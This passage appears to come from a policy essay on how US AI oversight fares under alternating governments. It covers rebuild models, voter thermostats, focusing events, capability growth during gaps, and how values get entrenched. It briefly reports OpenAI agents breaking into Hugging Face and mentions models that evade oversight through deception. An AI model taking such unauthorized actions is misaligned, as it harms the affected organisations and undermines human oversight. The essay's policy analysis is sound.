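| 6 years | Half a year | Hostile governments leave 0.1 more each time | 0.67, 0.77, 0.87, 0.97 |

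Even if the part that survives never grows, it makes a large difference. In the version with three years of building and half a year of dismantling, a hostile government that always leaves 0.2 standing brings the average back to 0.50. Saving a fifth of the body raises the average as much as slowing its dismantling from six months to three years.

A downward ratchet can also stay hidden for a long time. If each dismantling makes the next building take only 10% longer, the first four friendly governments still reach full capacity, because building initially takes a year less than their term. The fifth is the first to fall short, and it takes office 32 years after the model begins. Measuring how long an oversight body takes to recover would reveal the problem much earlier than measuring the capacity it finally reaches.

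### Which version the evidence resembles

In its first dismantling of AI oversight, the United States ended the compulsory reports but kept the testing office. Probably well over a fifth of the testing capacity that existed in January 2025 survived, even allowing for an unknown number of staff departures.

The hostile government also changed course about a third of the way through its term, when Trump signed his own testing order 498 days after the revocation. In the model, a government that dismantles everything in half a year but starts rebuilding at full speed on day 498 leaves its successor with a capacity of 0.88, and the average over the round rises from 0.34 to 0.67. The real gain was smaller because Washington did not rebuild at close to full speed in 2026. The testing office got no more money and stopped publishing.

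The evidence on whether rebuilding gets harder is mixed. The testing office gained new agreements with developers more easily in 2026 than in 2024, but it had more trouble finding a director. The new agreements expanded what the office already had, and the trouble finding a director may reflect only a disorganised department.

The older cases include almost every version. The airbag requirement ended up stronger after two decades of reversals. The Mexico City policy returns in full whenever a Republican wins the presidency. The agency is barred from reissuing the rule on lifting injuries, so the time needed to rebuild it is effectively unlimited. The Office of Technology Assessment does not fit the model, because the model assumes that every friendly government wants to rebuild.

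So far the American case looks most like the version in which something survives, but it covers less than half a round. If a president friendly to oversight took office in January 2029, the first peak to compare with January 2025 would come in January 2033.

### Voters as a thermostat

Public opinion could limit a ratchet in either direction. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared what Americans told pollsters about federal spending with what Congress appropriated between 1977 and 1991. The polls asked whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. Wlezien treated the answer, *R*, as the difference between the level of policy people prefer, *P\**, and the level they have, *P*. Changes in the three are therefore related by

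Δ*R* = Δ*P\** − Δ*P*.

If the government cuts a programme and people's preferred level stays the same, more of them will want an increase, just as a thermostat signals for heat when the room gets colder.

The pattern was strong for defence. When real defence appropriations rose by 1%, net support for more spending (the share answering "too little" minus the share answering "too much") fell by about 2.7 percentage points. For social programmes the fall was only 0.18 points, and people mostly responded to total social spending rather than to the budget of the programme they were asked about. Wlezien found no reliable response for crime, foreign aid or space exploration, and concluded that people learned little about decisions in those areas.

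A testing office with $10 million a year resembles foreign aid much more than defence in this respect. AI mattered to many voters in November 2026, but few of them could have known whether the office had gained or lost staff. They may react to a general impression that the government is going easy on AI companies, as voters reacted to social spending as a whole.

The public also responded to the appropriations Congress announced, but showed no separate response to the money agencies actually spent. If the same holds for AI, a president who announces a testing scheme might satisfy much of the demand for oversight without hiring any testers, and one who quietly leaves posts empty might provoke no demand at all.

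News coverage matters for the same reason. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), later research by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found that newspapers and television give people a good signal of where policy is heading, and that the public as a whole, including the less informed, responds to it. When an office publishes nothing, journalists have little basis for giving the public that signal about its work.

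The public's preferences can change too. In Wlezien's defence model, a ten-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union raised net support for military spending by almost seven points that year and six more the next. AI incidents may similarly raise the preferred level of oversight, which would help those trying to build it. But the thermostat also works against them, because a public that thinks the government has dealt with the danger will be less supportive of further increases.

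### Accidents and near misses

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. The events could also lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it.

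Attention does not always produce a law. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some disasters change policy and others don't. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over rules for cleaning up oil, because the damage was easy to see and outraged people. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland attributes this to the meltdown's intangible effects and the already polarised politics of nuclear power.

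AI incidents so far have been more like Three Mile Island than an oil spill. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no visible damage to film, and specialists had to explain what the agents had done and why it mattered. The main federal response that autumn was a voluntary accord. If an AI system shut down a region's hospitals, the harm would be easier to understand and would probably do more to get a statute through Congress.

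The event that most advanced AI oversight in 2026 was officials' alarm over Mythos Preview, which came before anyone had used the model to cause a disaster. Trump's testing order followed within two months. The response was fast, but it covered only the kind of danger that had prompted it.

Focusing events therefore make a permanent absence of oversight less likely, but nobody can count on them to restore it. They may come too late, or when the government prefers promises from companies to new laws. The review article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes them as opening a window for *potential* policy change, and says their effects vary over time and across fields.

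### Knowledge kept elsewhere

A country can rebuild faster if other people have kept the knowledge its own office lost. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute, and in June it began releasing more of the software behind its evaluations, in addition to Inspect. An American office starting again could use the published tools on its first day. It could not copy the access the British institute gets through its research agreement with Google DeepMind, because that depends on the company.

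Many of the people with the right skills now work for AI developers. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* records a 77% rise in documented safety and alignment work at the company between January and September, partly through hiring. A government office could one day recruit these people, but it would have to persuade them to leave their employers. US states are a much smaller source of such staff, because their laws so far mostly create duties for companies, not jobs for testers.

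Independent evaluators are another reserve of expertise. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also offered six METR staff access similar to an employee's. No national government had to fund or protect this expertise, so a change of government does not end it.

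When outside researchers assess an AI company, the company decides what the public learns. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a later government could hire METR's researchers for their judgement and still might have to negotiate again for the data.

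In October, Scott Kupor, the vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said that the government was "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance. This would build skills in private firms, where a hostile government could not easily disperse them.

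### What would make each rebuilding slower

The falling peaks in the model depend on a 50% penalty, which can be applied to real dates. The AISI took 446 days to reach about 30 employees. With the penalty, an office starting from nothing would need 669 days to reach that size after one complete dismantling, about 1,000 after two, and more than a four-year term after three. A small office could thus survive several rounds of serious damage before a friendly government ran out of time to restore it.

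Distrust among recruits is the most plausible source of such a penalty. Specialists who watched one director lose the job within days of being hired may want better pay or firmer guarantees before they join. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials asked for anonymity to protect people still working at the center from repercussions, and fear of repercussions could discourage applicants. This evidence is indirect, though. The AISI recruited well in 2024, when the work was new and had White House support, and a later government that clearly supported the office might recruit just as well.

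Losing access to companies' models could do more damage, but this has not happened yet in the United States, where the access agreements survived the change of government and then spread to more developers. If the agreements did lapse, a new office would have to negotiate with companies that were richer and used to choosing their own evaluators. Those companies could reasonably say that outside testers were already examining their models.

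Lost methods are probably the weakest of the three. Tests of AI models go out of date so quickly that even an intact office must keep replacing them. One British set of hacking tests includes tasks that take a human expert up to 12 hours. In 2026, Mythos Preview completed every task in the set that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt, so an office that lost such a set in a closure would lose little.

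A depleted oversight office would suffer badly from losing the people who can write a harder set of tests, and AI cannot yet replace them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which METR had models design new evaluations, and the nonprofit's staff judged none of them useful. If models improve at this, a depleted office could recover faster, but it would then rely on AI to design the tests of AI.

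### Seventeen times in 498 days

A gap in oversight can do lasting harm even if capacity later returns in full, because models keep improving in the meantime. One common measure of that improvement is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Task length here means how long a human expert would need.

Trump's own testing order came 498 days after the revocation. If the time horizon doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it doubled about 4.1 times in that period (498 / 122 ≈ 4.1). By this measure, the best models could handle tasks about 17 times as long at the end of the period as at the start (2^4.1 ≈ 17).

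The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which is an estimate. The four-month figure comes from the British AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which reanalysed METR's results at 80% reliability.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 498 days |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, since 2019 | 7 months | 5 times |
| British hacking tasks, late 2024 to February 2026 | 4.7 months | 11 times |
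| METR's tasks since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 15 times |
| The same, with Mythos Preview | 4 months | 17 times |
| METR's tasks since 2024, as estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | 48 times |

The seven-month rate comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. The fastest rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) got 109 days with its older set of tasks and 89 with a new one. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Four months is a reasonable middle figure, but the growth could be anywhere from 5 to 48 times.

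The organisations behind these figures also warn against reading too much into them. The British AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. It also limited how much text a model could process on each task, so its results understated what the models could do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has stated since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The tasks are mostly software problems with a clear right answer, and a horizon of eight hours does not mean that a model can do a professional's working day. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

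AI progress looks less dramatic on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about real research tasks inside the companies. He calculated that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while estimates based on benchmarks were more than 30 times higher. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could handle also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Still, OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October. Even measured on real tasks, models would change noticeably during a 498-day gap in government oversight.

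If an office closed with tests of up to one hour and reopened 498 days later with the same staff and tests, it would have regained all its old capacity, but its hardest test would be far too easy for AI models that could now complete 17-hour tasks. This does not mean the models would be 17 times as dangerous. The model of alternating governments does not account for outdated tests because it measures capacity against a fixed standard.

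The American gap was less serious, since CAISI kept testing throughout. But without mandatory reports, the government has no regular record of how abilities and safeguards changed in 2025. Testers use such a record to judge whether a new result is a jump or part of a trend.

A gap in oversight could do more harm next time, even if it lasts no longer, because models may improve more during it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought that using AI in research explained most of the speedup, but was very unsure of both estimates.

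Some events during a gap in oversight also can't be undone, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights. A fully restored office could warn people about the model but couldn't recall it.

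## How repeated swings can entrench values

A country could come through several changes of government with as much AI oversight as it started with, but with that oversight serving different values. It might have just as many testers, for example, but they might now check models only for hacking and ignore discrimination. Policy swings could entrench some values over others in four ways:

- **Filtering:** each government drops the commitments it dislikes, so only those that both camps accept stay in force throughout.
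- **Carry-over:** companies build a rule into their products and keep it there after the government revokes it.
- **Inheritance:** a new government uses the machinery it finds for its own purposes.
- **Timing:** the values in force when AI systems become hard to change last much longer than the others.

### Filtering: what both camps keep

Biden's Order 14110 began with eight guiding principles, which the Federal Register published in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026 states its policy aims in one paragraph. The table compares the two orders' aims, and its last column lists what the Trump administration did about each aim outside that order.

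| Aim in Order 14110 | In Order 14409 | Elsewhere under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI safe and secure | Only for cyber risks | CAISI also covers biological and chemical risks |
| Promote innovation and competition | Innovation, but nothing on dominant companies | Order 14179 seeks "global AI dominance" |
| Support and protect workers | Absent | The July 2025 action plan covers training |
| Advance equity and civil rights | Absent | Guidance on government AI dropped equity but still covers effects on civil rights |
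| Protect consumers | Absent as an aim, though it prioritises prosecuting AI-enabled crime | Existing consumer law still applies |
| Protect privacy and civil liberties | Absent | The same guidance covers effects on both |
| Manage the government's own use of AI | Cyber defence and hiring | Most of Biden's safeguards kept |
| Lead the world and share safeguards | Leadership, but no shared safeguards | CAISI opposes "burdensome" foreign rules |

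The comparison is somewhat unfair because Order 14409 takes up only three pages of the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's order, and an order on cybersecurity has no particular reason to mention collective bargaining. The last column is therefore better evidence of what the administration rejected.

Cyber defence persisted. Order 14110 treated it as one of several security problems, and Order 14409 is mostly about it. Biological risks dropped out of the presidential testing scheme, but the U.S. Department of Commerce kept them in CAISI's mission, under which the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks". Loss of human control is in a weaker position. Order 14110's definition of a dangerous model covered models that could evade human oversight through deception, but neither Order 14409 nor Commerce's statement mentions that risk.

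Rivalry with China persisted too, although neither Biden's principles nor Order 14409 names the country. Keeping the United States ahead is a goal of both documents. Biden also wanted to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", but the Federal Register text of Order 14409 mentions foreign rivals only as adversaries who might steal American technology.

AI policy lost more of its protections for workers than for civil rights. Biden's principles covered surveillance at work, job quality and a role for unions, and the 2025 action plan replaced these mainly with training. The guidance on government AI still requires agencies to apply safeguards to systems whose decisions significantly affect civil rights.

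The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The direction is right, but the clearer change is from addressing many kinds of harm to addressing one. The examples also fit the orders poorly. Order 14110 dealt more with testing and discrimination than with building human values into models, and Order 14409's benchmark measures how well a model can attack other systems, not how well it is protected.

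Alternation between parties may not explain the narrowing in the United States. Britain's centre-left government also removed bias from its institute's remit, and it didn't have to satisfy a party hostile to that work. Something else must have encouraged the British change, such as models' growing skill at hacking or the hope of attracting AI investment, and the same factors could have influenced the United States.

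Hacking skill explains Order 14409, which Mythos Preview prompted, much better than it explains the April 2025 guidance. Better hacking gives an agency no reason to stop telling people that an algorithm handled their benefits claim. The British case is not fully independent of the American one, because the change came 25 days after Trump took office, when ministers had reason to stay close to Washington. Britain also moved the work on bias elsewhere instead of rejecting it.

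So far only one camp has had a chance to remove the other's commitments. If filtering is at work, civil rights and worker protection will stay weak even after a president who supports them takes office, whereas both will return if the parties are simply taking turns. The two accounts predict the same events for 2025 and 2026, so those events can't show which is right. A new president's first orders wouldn't settle the question either, because a president can restore a paragraph of principles in a day. It would be better to check whether agencies had the staff and methods to apply those principles a few years later.

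Filtering could matter even if every dropped principle returned. In the earlier model of alternating governments, with three years to build and half a year to dismantle, an aim that only one party supports averages about a third of full capacity, while an aim that both support reaches full capacity and stays there. After several rounds, most of the experienced people and tested methods would be devoted to the shared aims, and a specialist choosing a career would have good reason to prefer work on those aims.

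### Carry-over: Order 14319 and "woke AI"

Trump signed Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), says that the government should hesitate to regulate what private AI models do but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. It therefore works through purchasing. Agencies may buy only large language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

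- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admits uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** the model does not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It defines DEI broadly, to include distorting facts about race and sex and using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. New contracts must require compliance with both principles. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

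Biden's principles and Order 14319 both oppose bias but mean nearly opposite things by it. Biden was mainly worried about systems that treat disadvantaged groups worse, while Order 14319 counts some of the ideas people use to detect such treatment as bias. Someone who searched the two documents for shared words could conclude that the commitment had survived, even though it had almost reversed.

The Office of Management and Budget issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. They are milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, user guides and a way for users to report bad answers. Leading developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask about training, hidden instructions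 to the model, the results of bias tests, and any changes the vendor made to comply with governments other than the US federal government, which would include the EU and California.

The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance does not prohibit any particular model. It also exempts national security systems and models that agencies obtain under free, open-source licences. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions on the two principles in May.

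For carry-over to happen, developers would first have to change their training or tests because of the order. Two of them published work on political bias soon after the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) appeared 78 days after it. The company asked its models roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased from five political positions. Another model graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as its own or covering only one side. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions reduced the models' neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

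Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) followed in November. It used 1,350 pairs of requests that approached the same topic from opposite sides to check whether a model helped equally with both. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Both companies graded their own products, mostly with their own models, although Anthropic published its test so that others could repeat it.

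Neither company mentions the order. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI", and that campaign may well have affected the timing. However, Anthropic says it had been training Claude to avoid taking partisan sides since early 2024 and reporting political bias tests since February 2025, five months before the order. Customers had also given developers a reason to act. Harrison (2025) described a Stanford study, published two months before the order, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models. More users trusted the answers when the researchers had prompted the models to be neutral.

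The companies may also have influenced the government. The December guidance gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test, and this closely resembles the method Anthropic had described four weeks earlier. The similarity makes it harder to attribute the tests to the order, though it doesn't prove that officials copied the method.

How long a rule lasts inside a product depends on where the developer puts it. A company can rewrite a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) in minutes, and Anthropic says it updates Claude's regularly. Changes made through training last at least until the next model. A test can last longest, because each new model has to match the previous score and nobody has much reason to delete the test. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, so it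 may soon become clear which tests companies keep when agencies stop asking for them.

Carry-over is already clearer in laws than in products. The computing threshold in Biden's executive order lost its force in January 2025, but laws in California, New York and South Korea use the same number or a similar one. Drafters probably copied it because it was available and companies already knew it. The threshold is a technical definition, though, which is easier to copy than a contested value.

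### Inheritance: using the machinery that is there

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) argues that procedures designed to keep officials honest can later help a government misuse an agency. The paper is about agencies that use AI to make administrative decisions, not the oversight of AI companies. An agency can't defend an AI system's uncertain judgements in court unless it turns them into fixed criteria, standard reasons and records. A new government that wants, for example, to harass its opponents through a regulator can study those criteria, submit a decision, see whether it passes, and revise it until it does. In an agency that doesn't use AI for these decisions, the government would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or talk to the press.

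Peterson calls the line between decisions that pass review and decisions that trigger a challenge the "alignment surface". He models the search for a way past it as a series of attempts. If each attempt has a probability *q* of passing review and lasting long enough to do harm, and a government can make *M* attempts at each of *N* decision points, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*MN*).

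Suppose *q* is 1% and *M* is 20. The chance of success is about 18% with one decision point and about 87% with ten. Limiting officials to five attempts at each of the ten points lowers the chance to about 39%. The formula assumes that success at one point is independent of success at another. In practice, a trick that works in one office may work in others with the same software, which would make wide use of AI riskier than the formula implies.

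More standardisation can therefore help at first and do harm later. Let *s* be the degree of standardisation, from 0 to 1, and *F*₀ the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds. The total chance of serious abuse by a government that wants to commit it is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)*e*^(−μ),

where μ measures how productive the search for loopholes is. Clear rules and records make open lawbreaking harder, so *F*₀ falls as *s* rises, but they also make the review more predictable, so μ rises. Suppose *F*₀ = 0.5(1 − *s*)² and μ = 0.5*s*. The total risk is 50% with no standardisation, falls to a minimum of about 32% when *s* is 0.55, and climbs back to 39% when everything is standardised.

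These numbers are only illustrative, and Peterson offers no data of his own. The rise at the end depends on two assumptions. Each further round of standardisation must deter open abuse less than the previous round did, and it must not remove too much of the legal grey area where loopholes exist. Peterson acknowledges that the rise can disappear if clearer rules shrink this area fast enough. He also holds safeguards fixed in the model while agencies expand their use of AI, reasoning that staffing an independent reviewer takes longer than installing software.

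He does not recommend keeping fewer records. In an extension that separates records for outside overseers from standard criteria that insiders can learn, the records only reduce the risk and the criteria only increase it. He suggests limiting how often officials can resubmit a decision, separating the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and reversing abuses faster. He also expects later governments to repair an inherited system only partly, because once the worst of the danger has gone, they gain too little from further rebuilding to justify it. Researchers could check this prediction after a change of government, but nobody has done so yet.

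Federal purchasing is a simpler example of inheritance. Biden's administration wrote rules for how agencies buy AI, Trump's replaced them in April 2025, and the December guidance added the two principles to the same process. A later president could keep the contract clause and the demand for bias tests but define bias as unequal treatment of racial groups. The budget office's version of the neutrality principle already makes this easier by leaving out the words "such as DEI".

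If a Democratic president used the same clause for different ends, the clause would survive but the value it serves would change. Inheritance alone is therefore evidence against the entrenchment of particular values. It might still entrench the practice of using government contracts to influence what models say about politics, because both parties would have a reason to keep the clause.

### Timing: when systems stop changing

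*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the strongest version of the timing argument. It concludes that advanced AI would make it technologically feasible to keep a set of values in force for millions of years. Institutions normally drift because their members die, forget or change their minds. An institution run by AI systems could store its goals digitally, keep many copies, compare them to catch errors, and check its decisions against the originals.

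Their argument depends on demanding conditions. AI must be able to do essentially all the work of running and defending the institution, and its builders must know how to make it pursue the goals they specify. The institution must also be able to survive natural disasters and be too powerful for any outside rival to overthrow. They argue that such an institution is possible, which is a much weaker claim than saying that someone will build one.

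In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues more broadly that choices made this century could permanently affect the value of the future, even if no single institution controls everything. This could happen through, for example, AI-run institutions, leaders who live much longer, people who deliberately lock in their own values or those of the AI systems they design, or groups that settle distant parts of space that are easier to defend than to attack. His argument requires that the usual sources of change, such as death, conquest and new technology, become much weaker, and that the outcome still depends on who acts early. If every society would eventually reach the same values, it would make little difference who was in charge when change slowed down.

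None of these conditions holds today. Companies replace their leading models within months, and a US president can rewrite purchasing rules at any time. The lock-in literature is therefore not evidence that Order 14110 or Order 14409 has entrenched anything, but it is a reason to care which values are in force if AI systems become hard to change.

Unequal speeds would affect those odds. Suppose the moment comes at random in the same model of alternating governments. An aim that both parties support would almost certainly be in working order, while one that only one party supports would have about a one-in-three chance of being above half capacity. Filtering and timing would then reinforce each other, and cyber defence would be much more likely to last than protection for workers.

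### May one government bind the next?

The democratic objection to entrenchment is that today's majority has no better claim to rule than tomorrow's. Thomas Jefferson made this objection in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should expire after 19 years. A modern version uses the idea of non-domination, which *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Non-domination requires that people subject to a decision have a practical way to challenge and override it. Future voters cannot take part in today's decision, so if they also cannot repeal it, they have no say in it.

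The objection is especially strong where people disagree about values. Many Democrats would resent a permanent definition of neutrality taken from Order 14319, and many Republicans would resent making Biden's equity principle permanent. AI policy is also new enough that either side might later regret what it had made permanent.

Defenders of entrenchment reply that later voters cannot reverse every loss. They can repeal a bad testing law, but they can't recall a dangerous model's weights once someone has published them, or bring back people who died in an attack the model made possible. They also couldn't vote out a group that had used AI to take lasting control of the government. A government that allows such things also binds its successors, without passing any law. Madison made a related argument to Jefferson, that one generation's decisions can benefit later ones, which may then fairly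 share the burden.

This reply justifies much less than its supporters sometimes want. It supports protecting later voters' ability to choose, for example by requiring tests before a release that nobody can undo, but not permanent rules on what models output about race, since a later government can change those outputs by contract. Even this narrower use is disputable, because people disagree about which losses are permanent. Someone who believes that falling behind China in AI would be irreversible could use the same argument to justify a ban on regulation that later majorities could not repeal.

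Expiry dates are one compromise. The December 2025 guidance has an expiry date, so its supporters have to defend it again. That suits a disputed rule about political neutrality, but it is riskier for a rule against irreversible harm, because a dangerous release could happen in the weeks after the rule lapses. Congress could instead require regular review of such a rule but keep it in force until a majority votes to repeal it.
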